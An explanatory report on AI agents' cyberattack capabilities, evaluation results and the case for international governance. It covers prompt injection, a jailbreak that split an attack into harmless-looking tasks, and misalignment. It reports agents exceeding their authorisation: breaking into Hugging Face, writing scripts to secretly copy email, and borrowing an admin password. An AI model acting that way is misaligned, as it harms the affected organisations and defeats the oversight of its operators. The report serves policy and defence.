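# AI agents, cyberattacks and software vulnerabilities as reasons for urgent international AI governance

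## AI agents, software vulnerabilities and the argument for urgent action

The international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the agreements, standards and institutions through which states try to manage the technology together. In 2026 much of the debate about it concerned computer security. By then, some AI systems could find and exploit software flaws with little human help, and in several tests they broke into real organisations without being told to. On 21 September 2026 a group of political leaders cited such events in a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The call asks members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution, according to the Hindustan Times article *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

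The argument that a cyber break-in justifies a new institution to govern AI has several steps, and a person can accept some and reject others. Most of the steps depend on how AI agents work and how intruders get into computer networks.

### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and permissions, and that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which on its own can do little more than take in text and produce text. The other parts of an agent are external tools, external data sources, a memory and a planning procedure, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), joint guidance published in May 2026 by the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. There is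 no more precise agreed definition. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more complex its goal and surroundings are, and the more independently and adaptably it works.

Imagine a surveying firm with thirty staff. Its network consists of a website where clients log in to collect their reports, a mail server, a file server with ten years of plans and contracts, and an accounts program. The office manager asks an agent to find the clients who have not paid their March invoices and send each a reminder.

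The software that runs the agent passes this request to the model, along with a list of tools for searching the accounts, opening files and sending emails. The model returns a short plan and a request to use the first tool. The software, not the model, then opens the accounts using the agent's credentials, a password or digital key that proves to the accounts program who is asking. The search returns a list of 41 invoices, nine of them with no payment recorded. The software adds this list to the text the model works from, and the model requests the latest bank statement, which shows that two of the nine clients paid yesterday. The model drafts emails to the other seven, requests that the software send them, and stops once it receives the confirmations.

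Nobody had programmed the step with the bank statement. The model produced it because the goal called for it. This ability is largely what makes an agent useful, but it also makes the agent hard to predict. Generative AI comes with no clear guarantees about its behaviour, as the US National Academies point out in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), and even expert users cannot always foresee what it will do. The firm can still set the agent's permissions in advance, for example by letting it read the accounts but not change them, and send mail but not delete it.

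Suppose the model misreads the list and treats all 41 invoices as unpaid. A chatbot would produce a wrong list, and the office manager would throw it away after remembering that several of these clients have paid. The agent sends 41 demands, 34 of them to clients who owe nothing. If its permissions also let it lock late payers out of the website, those 34 clients lose access to their reports. It then records all 41 as reminded, and the next month it relies on that record and threatens legal action.

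The model made the same mistake both times. The extra harm arose because the model had access to tools and permissions, and because each step assumed the previous one was correct. The National Academies warn that both errors and deliberate manipulation can spread through automated workflows in this way. In a notice accompanying the joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) therefore advised organisations to introduce agents gradually and for low-risk tasks, with strict limits on their privileges and with human oversight.

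### How an intruder gets in

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what the system should prevent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, and most of them cover weak procedures as well as faulty code. The surveyors' website has faulty code in its upload form, which should accept only photographs from clients but also accepts a program disguised as a photograph. The firm also has a weak procedure, because its technician keeps an administrator password in a text file on the web server.

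An exploit is a working method that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause an effect, in this case a file built so that the web server runs it. The engineers' association IEEE notes that a flaw does no harm until somebody has both the means to exploit it and a route to it. Anyone on the internet can reach the upload form, so its flaw is more urgent than the same flaw would be in a program on the file server, which only staff can reach.

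The surveyors bought the upload form from a supplier who maintains it for thousands of customers. The fault is a zero-day as long as the supplier does not know about it or has not had time to fix it. The fix is a patch, a corrected piece of the software, and it protects only the customers who install it. The surveyors install patches once a month, because a hurried update once stopped their accounts program for a day. Repair therefore involves two delays, one until the supplier learns of the fault and fixes it, and another until the customer installs the patch.

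Intrusions tend to run through stages. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, name four that AI agents can already reproduce: exploitation, malware installation, lateral movement and exfiltration. Reconnaissance comes before these. The intruder checks which version of the upload form the surveyors' website uses, then exploits the form by sending in the disguised file. Once the server has run the file, the intruder installs malware, hostile software that keeps a way in open after a restart. The intruder then moves laterally, using the administrator password from the text file to log in to the file server. In the exfiltration stage, the intruder copies plans and contracts to a computer outside.

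Attackers have long had an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to secure every device and entry point at all times. The advantage shrinks once an intruder is inside, since the intruder must get through each later stage and the firm can stop the attack at any of them. If the technician had kept the password somewhere else, the intruder might have got no further than the web server.

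AI may widen the gap between attackers and defenders, at least for a while. The National Academies expect it to reduce the time attackers need for reconnaissance, finding vulnerabilities and deceiving staff. They think patching and monitoring will be harder to speed up, because several teams have to coordinate and take care not to break anything. Over the longer term, they think AI could favour defenders if investment is sustained.

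Researchers use a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack or defence, to test how far an agent can get through these stages. They might copy the surveyors' network, including the text file, and fill it with invented clients. They put the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that should keep it from reaching anything outside. An agent that steals the invented contracts has done what the researchers asked, but if it escapes the sandbox and breaks into a real company's network, it has carried out a real attack, even though it may have used the same skills.

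### Misuse, hijacking and unauthorised action

The cause of an intrusion by an AI agent matters a great deal to anyone who wants to prevent the next one, though such intrusions look much the same to the surveyors whatever the cause.

An agent may carry out an attack because a criminal told it to. This is misuse, harm that a person directs an AI system to do. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a case in which someone had used its model Claude to attack several networks at once. Dotterrer and colleagues report that the agent ran freely available attack tools with little human direction and succeeded despite flaws in its reasoning. A company can refuse such requests, watch for them and close accounts. It has much less control over an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it.

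Or an outsider may have hijacked an agent that works for the firm. The usual method is prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as instructions. A client's email might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to forward the newest contract to a certain address. The office manager wouldn't see it, but the invoice agent would, and it already has permission to open files and send mail. The attacker therefore needs no exploit for the upload form and no stolen password. This case also has a human culprit, but refusing service to criminals would not help because the agent belongs to the victim. Instead, the firm has to limit what its agent reads and what it is allowed to do.

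In the remaining case, nobody wanted an attack. The accounts program rejects the agent's login, so the agent searches the network for another way to finish its task, finds the administrator password and uses it. This is an unauthorised action, a step that the agent's operator or the affected system's owner did not allow. An agent that has been asked to hack can also take unauthorised actions if it exceeds the limits of the request. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked them to hack inside a controlled environment and had not authorised them to steal credentials, as the Los Angeles Times explained in *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026).

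In their guidance, the five countries' agencies similarly distinguish threats to agents from risks that arise from the agents' own behaviour, according to the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). Real cases can blur this distinction. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected, but was not sure, that training to resist prompt injection had caused this, the Hindustan Times reported in *‘Significant loss of control’*. If so, training meant to protect the agent from hijacking helped lead it to prepare an unauthorised action.

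Misalignment is one of two stronger terms often applied to unauthorised actions. It means that an AI system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with its users' or developers' intentions. A series of steps that all serve the same unwanted goal is harder to explain as a mistake than a single use of a borrowed password. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, makes this distinction throughout. It was written by forty experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. In a passage that Common Dreams quoted in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the experts observe that developers can often fix ordinary mistakes by making a system more competent. Greater competence can make misalignment more harmful, because the system gets better at pursuing the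 wrong goal.

The other term is loss of control. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses it for cases where people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. If the surveyors notice the borrowed password, cancel it and shut the agent down within the hour, the agent has acted without authorisation, but they have kept control, at least that time.

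### The six premises

The case for urgent international action draws on all of these risks. Set out in order, it has six premises.

1. Capability: AI systems can carry out much of a cyberattack.
2. Exposure: software and agents in use contain flaws that people and AI systems find faster than anyone repairs them.
3. Control: agents sometimes attack without being told to.
4. Spillover: the harm crosses borders, so no state can manage it alone.
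5. Institution: an international institution could reduce the risk in ways present arrangements cannot.
6. Time: waiting costs more than acting on incomplete evidence.

If AI agents could not exploit software vulnerabilities, the rest of the argument would matter little. A criminal's agent, or one that had escaped from a test, would try to break in through the surveyors' upload form and fail, leaving only a log entry. Governments might still worry about agents for other reasons, but not because of cyberattacks.

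Exposure depends on how fast flaws are fixed relative to how fast they are found. If maintainers and customers closed flaws as fast as anyone found them, a skilled agent would seldom get in, and its skill could even be welcome, since maintainers can use the same search. A large number of discoveries therefore does not prove exposure, because a thousand flaws that everyone has patched within a day matter less than ten that stay open for a year.

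Suppose instead that agents attacked only on somebody's instructions, so that the premise about control was false. Misuse and hijacking would remain, so a good part of the argument would still hold, but governments would focus on who gets access to capable models and on the security of agents in use. They would have less reason to look into how companies train and test models. Fears about loss of control depend much more heavily on the control premise than the rest of the argument does. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, names three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system. The system's goal is misaligned, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings leave it room to do so. These correspond fairly closely to the argument's premises about control, capability and exposure.

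The spillover argument claims that harm crosses borders and that states therefore cannot protect themselves alone. The second claim does not automatically follow from the first, because a state might protect itself well enough by securing its own networks and regulating the companies on its soil. National law would then be enough, and an international body would be useful but not necessary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. Even a state with perfect defences at home would therefore miss some patterns if it relied only on what it could see itself.

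The fifth premise compares an international institution with national agencies and existing cooperation, so showing that the institution could do some good would not establish it. The leaders' Call, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), envisages a body that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states when models cross capability thresholds. Verification means that an outside party checks whether a state or company does what it has promised. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards or consultations are meant to begin. If such a body could add nothing to what national agencies and existing cooperation achieve, it would be the wrong remedy, even though the danger would be just as great. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the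 White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator at the UN Security Council on 23 September and urged governments to build their own expertise and share best practices. A government could accept every premise up to spillover and still agree with him.

The argument for urgency also depends on whether waiting would do more harm than acting early, and both harms are hard to measure. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in a passage quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*: by the time the evidence for a large decision exists, it may be too late to make it. Secretary-General António Guterres said in July that "the cost of waiting is rising", according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Acting early has drawbacks too, such as standards that fit last year's systems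 and prove hard to change. If acting early would do more harm than waiting, the same institution might still be a good idea, but states would do better to spend the next few years on measurement and build it afterwards.

A premise can also be true of one risk and false of another, so the argument for acting on a particular risk needs premises that are true of that risk. If a criminal can steer an agent through a whole intrusion, that is evidence of the agent's capability and of the risk of misuse, but it isn't evidence that an agent would do the same without being asked. Similarly, an agent's attempt to break out of a test doesn't prove that it could get through a well-defended network.

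## How well AI systems carry out cyberattacks

Most of the public evidence that AI systems can carry out cyberattacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, often before their release. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

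Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, so AISI also built cyber ranges, where a model has to complete dozens of steps in sequence and keep track of what it found in earlier ones.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about twenty machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. At the surveying firm, it would begin after the break-in through the upload form and would still have to reach the file server and the rest of the network.

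AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and in April 2026 it became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Ten attempts are too few to show that Mythos Preview had become twice as good within weeks. A model with a true success rate of 45% would score exactly three out of ten about 17% of the time and exactly six about 16% of the time.

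A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives intervals of about 11–60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts and 31–83% for 6 in 10, which overlap widely. A direct comparison is no more decisive, because nine successes scattered at random over two sets of ten attempts would split at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. GPT-5.5's own results have also varied. It finished 2 of 10 attempts in an earlier AISI test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

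The newer version of Mythos Preview was probably better than the April version. Part of the evidence is that it also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, and the April version had got stuck in the ordinary office computers that surround the industrial equipment.

Small samples are less of a problem for the results that AISI published on 1 December 2026, which come from a harder range called Zero Energy. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, whose builders arranged its weaknesses into a route for the attacker, Zero Energy has no planted route, and its security controls are stronger, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber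 Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the UK AISI's hardened cyber range in all 11 completed runs, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that the fastest run solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50 of model usage. *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives median run times and costs of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

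| Range | Model | Published | Full attacks completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
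| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

How the two models solved Zero Energy may matter as much as how often they solved it. They received only an objective, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI describes them forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Defenders would have some idea of what to prepare for if models only recombined published techniques, but these results make it harder to count on that limit.

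### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, and models face no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. In April, AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access.

Zero Energy fills some of these gaps. It has automated protection on its machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for privileged administration. But it has no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI also switched off one of Windows' stronger protections for passwords and keys because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards. The network is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

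A misconfigured router also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started "from a position of assumed compromise", as AISI put it (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The next version of the range will test outside and inside starts separately. Until then, the result is evidence of what these models do inside a hardened network, but only weak evidence of how often they would get in.

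Other features of the tests understate what the models can do. AISI used no human operator to steer them, and it expects that larger budgets and better supporting software would improve the results. It calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That seems right for the network AISI built, but the same models might do worse against a company whose staff are watching for attacks, because the test included no security team.

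The most important omission is probably a security team. A competent team would have many chances to notice an intruder and cut it off during a 15-hour run, and an agent that tries one experiment after another against hardened services is likely to attract attention. Limited direct evidence on stealth comes from Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at an average of 52% of tasks on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the average rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. If this holds more widely, models have recently become much better at breaking in but not much better at evading detection.

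Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. A business like the surveyors', with an administrator password in a text file and nobody on watch at night, is more like The Last Ones than Zero Energy.

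In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI agents could not reliably carry out long attacks by themselves. The April results weakened that conclusion but did not refute it, because the model still failed seven times out of ten against an undefended network. By December two models had completed the attack in all 23 finished runs against a much better protected network. The February conclusion is therefore out of date for simulated networks without a security team. None of AISI's ranges was built to test whether it still holds for well-defended real networks.

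### How fast the ability is growing

Ranges are expensive to build and AISI had only two in May, so it measures the pace of progress with a larger set of short, self-contained tasks. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time and calls this the model's time horizon at 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. It should therefore solve about four out of five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's set and the model is limited to 2.5 million tokens on each.

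The 16-minute figure measures how long a human takes, not how long the model works. The 80% reliability also does not carry over to a whole intrusion. If an attack consisted of ten such tasks in a row, with no second chances, a model with an 80% chance of solving each would complete the attack about 11% of the time. Real intruders get second chances, and models are increasingly good at recovering from their errors, which is one reason AISI needs ranges as well as short tasks.

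In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the revised rate the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the earlier one. A horizon of 16 minutes would take just under two years to reach an eight-hour working day at the faster rate and more than three years at the slower one.

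Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so its tests cannot measure the limits of a model that solves every task. In May AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a single jump or the beginning of a faster trend. By December it saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow.

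The doubling times are based on fairly few observations. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It fitted the curve to a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them changes the doubling time of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Two independent estimates are close to AISI's. The research organisation METR measures time horizons for software work in general, and AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's data. Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, found that offensive cyber ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, but at 50%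 reliability, which always gives a longer horizon than 80%. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, and a government would be overconfident to plan around a particular number of months. There is good evidence, however, that the horizon doubles within a year, and probably within half a year.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AI companies also rate their own models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, which had not yet been released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September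 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. OpenAI discounts this score because the model's training data probably included some of the flaws. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore also tested it on 20 flaws that became public only after its training data ended. GPT-6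 Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

The most telling tests did not start from a known flaw. OpenAI's experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and a few standard research tools, and told it to compromise the browser. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the released product's protections. OpenAI then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a similar test on the core of an operating system, the model took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

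A browser and an operating system are serious targets, but two products are not obviously "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular's tests cover a wider range of targets and are less favourable to the rating. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, which use current software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database system and on an up-to-date mobile device. It solved none of the seven challenges in the top category, "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular also ran its browser challenge with an important protective layer disabled, so a real attacker would have needed a further exploit to get out of the browser.

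Irregular sorted its challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and only 30% of the "Medium" ones. People seem to be poor at predicting which challenges will be difficult for a model, which is one reason for caution about the failures on the Elite challenges. Another is that there were only seven Elite challenges.

The other condition, devising a new strategy against a hardened target when given only a general goal, has been the better supported of the two since December. Zero Energy matches it fairly closely, because the models received one objective and found routes that the builders had not planted. Constantin reports that AISI concluded its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at the Critical level. It is still debatable whether the target was "hardened" in the relevant sense, because it had no security team and the models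 were given a head start inside the network. The rating is best read as OpenAI's judgement that the evidence had become strong enough to require precautions, since OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided what counted as passing.

### How soon others will have it

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy tests, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer can do. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses many requests, and OpenAI restricts its most advanced cyber abilities to selected users. When testers tried to trick GPT-6 Astra into giving forbidden cyber assistance, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because an attacker can try more than once, OpenAI also monitors how people use the model and acts against accounts that abuse it.

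None of this works for open-weight models, whose users can often train away the refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that these models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges it performed more like Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

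The larger gap on the ranges matters because the capability premise is mainly about long attacks. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. It treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, would arrive between January and April 2027. Haigh of the NCSC assumes a lag of 4 to 6 months and expects comparable open models during 2027. AISI measured the lag on models from before the jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview in April, and it warns that the figure does not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce that jump on the same schedule.

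Cost is unlikely to deter attackers for long. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight but got less far than the other two. At these prices, an attacker can afford many failed attempts. A success rate of 3 in 10 may look unreliable in a test but be enough for a criminal who has a thousand possible victims and does not need to succeed against any particular one.

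### What criminals and states have done with it

Tests show what a model can do when researchers set it up well. The best-known evidence from a real campaign is a case that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and reported that November. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and attributes the group, with high confidence, to the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. It deceived Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into helping by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

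According to Anthropic, the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while humans chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. That percentage drew the most attention and doubt. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders check whether the same intruder has attacked them. He also said the techniques it described were off-the-shelf ones that existing tools can detect. Dan Tentler, another security specialist, asked why attackers would get so much more useful work out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic also initially overstated the attack's speed. A day after publication, it corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

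The critics are right that outsiders cannot check the 80–90% figure. Anthropic did not publish the logs, and the share of "tactical work" depends on what counts as a task. But Anthropic also reported failures that a company trying to exaggerate might have left out. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

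The account also fits AISI's measurements. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in the month it detected the campaign, could complete tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% reliability. A model of that generation could not have run a long intrusion from a single instruction, but it could have done most of the small jobs in an attack that humans had planned and divided up. On this reading, GTG-1002 is good evidence that AI can do much of the work of an attack, but weak evidence that it can carry one out without human direction.

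A more sweeping claim, that 80% of ransomware attacks use AI, deserves far less weight. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The figure comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security. Based on some 2,800 incidents, the paper reported that groups that use AI carried out about 81% of the ransomware events recorded in 2024. That does not show that the attacks themselves used AI, since a group may use a chatbot to translate its ransom notes and otherwise carry out its attacks as before.

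The paper's classification of the groups as AI-driven was also doubtful. Beaumont, who tracks many of them, said the paper offered no evidence that they used AI, and pointed out that it listed Emotet, an old malware operation, as AI-driven. By early November 2025 MIT Sloan had taken the paper off its website and posted a notice that the authors were revising it in response to recent reviews. This was not a formal retraction, but the 80% figure is not reliable enough to cite as a finding.

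More recent cases are harder to judge. The Jakarta Post reported in December 2026 that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a chatbot polishing a phishing email to an agent moving through a network by itself, and only the second would be a real-world counterpart to what the models did in Zero Energy.

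## Flaws in widely used software and the speed of repair

An agent that can move through a network still needs an unrepaired flaw to exploit. The exposure premise is that people and AI systems find flaws faster than anyone repairs them. In ordinary software, from web browsers to the surveyors' upload form, AI has made flaws much easier to find, but repair still depends on people at almost every step.

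### How a model finds a flaw

The older automated method is fuzzing, in which a testing tool feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing requires no understanding of the code, so it is cheap to run on a large scale, but it can easily miss a flaw that only a very unusual input triggers.

A language model works more like a human reviewer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic put a program and its code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5.

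Separate copies of the model then took one file each. Each copy read the code, formed a hypothesis about what could go wrong, ran the program to test it, and tried again if the test failed. It finished by reporting either no flaw or a flaw with an input that triggered it. Another copy then judged whether the flaw was real and serious.

One result, a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, shows what this adds to fuzzing. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no slice", but a frame can have enough slices that one of them is also numbered 65,535. The software then mistakes a block that does not exist for part of that slice and writes data where it should not. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so random inputs are very unlikely to trigger the flaw. It had been in the code since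 2010, and every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it. It was not especially dangerous, since Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. The whole search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and found several other flaws.

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool with an estimated thirty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he writes that AI tools detect when code does not match its own comments or an internet protocol's specification. He considers them much better than any earlier code analyser, though he has seen them find only new examples of familiar kinds of flaw.

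AI systems had already shown that they could repair flaws as well as find them. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems worked on widely used open-source programs without human help. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the flaws it had planted and patched 43 of those. They also found 18 real flaws. A patch counted in the competition if it passed the organisers' tests, but in ordinary use a maintainer must accept it and customers must install it.

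### What Anthropic claimed and what others could confirm

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so the company withheld the details, and outsiders could check little of the claim at the time. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some findings so that it could later prove it had already made them.

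Some evidence for the claim has emerged since. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Public records credit Anthropic's models with finding flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD operating systems. These records cover only open-source software, so they cannot settle the claim about systems such as Windows.

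Anthropic (2026) also publishes running totals for its search of open-source software. The figures for 2 November cover all its Claude models.

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every crash or suspected flaw, before any human check |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | Mainly findings that looked serious |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 | Also duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
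| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 3,225 of these without an independent check |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | The maintainer replied, but did not necessarily agree |
| Patched | 629 | A fix exists, but users may not have installed it |

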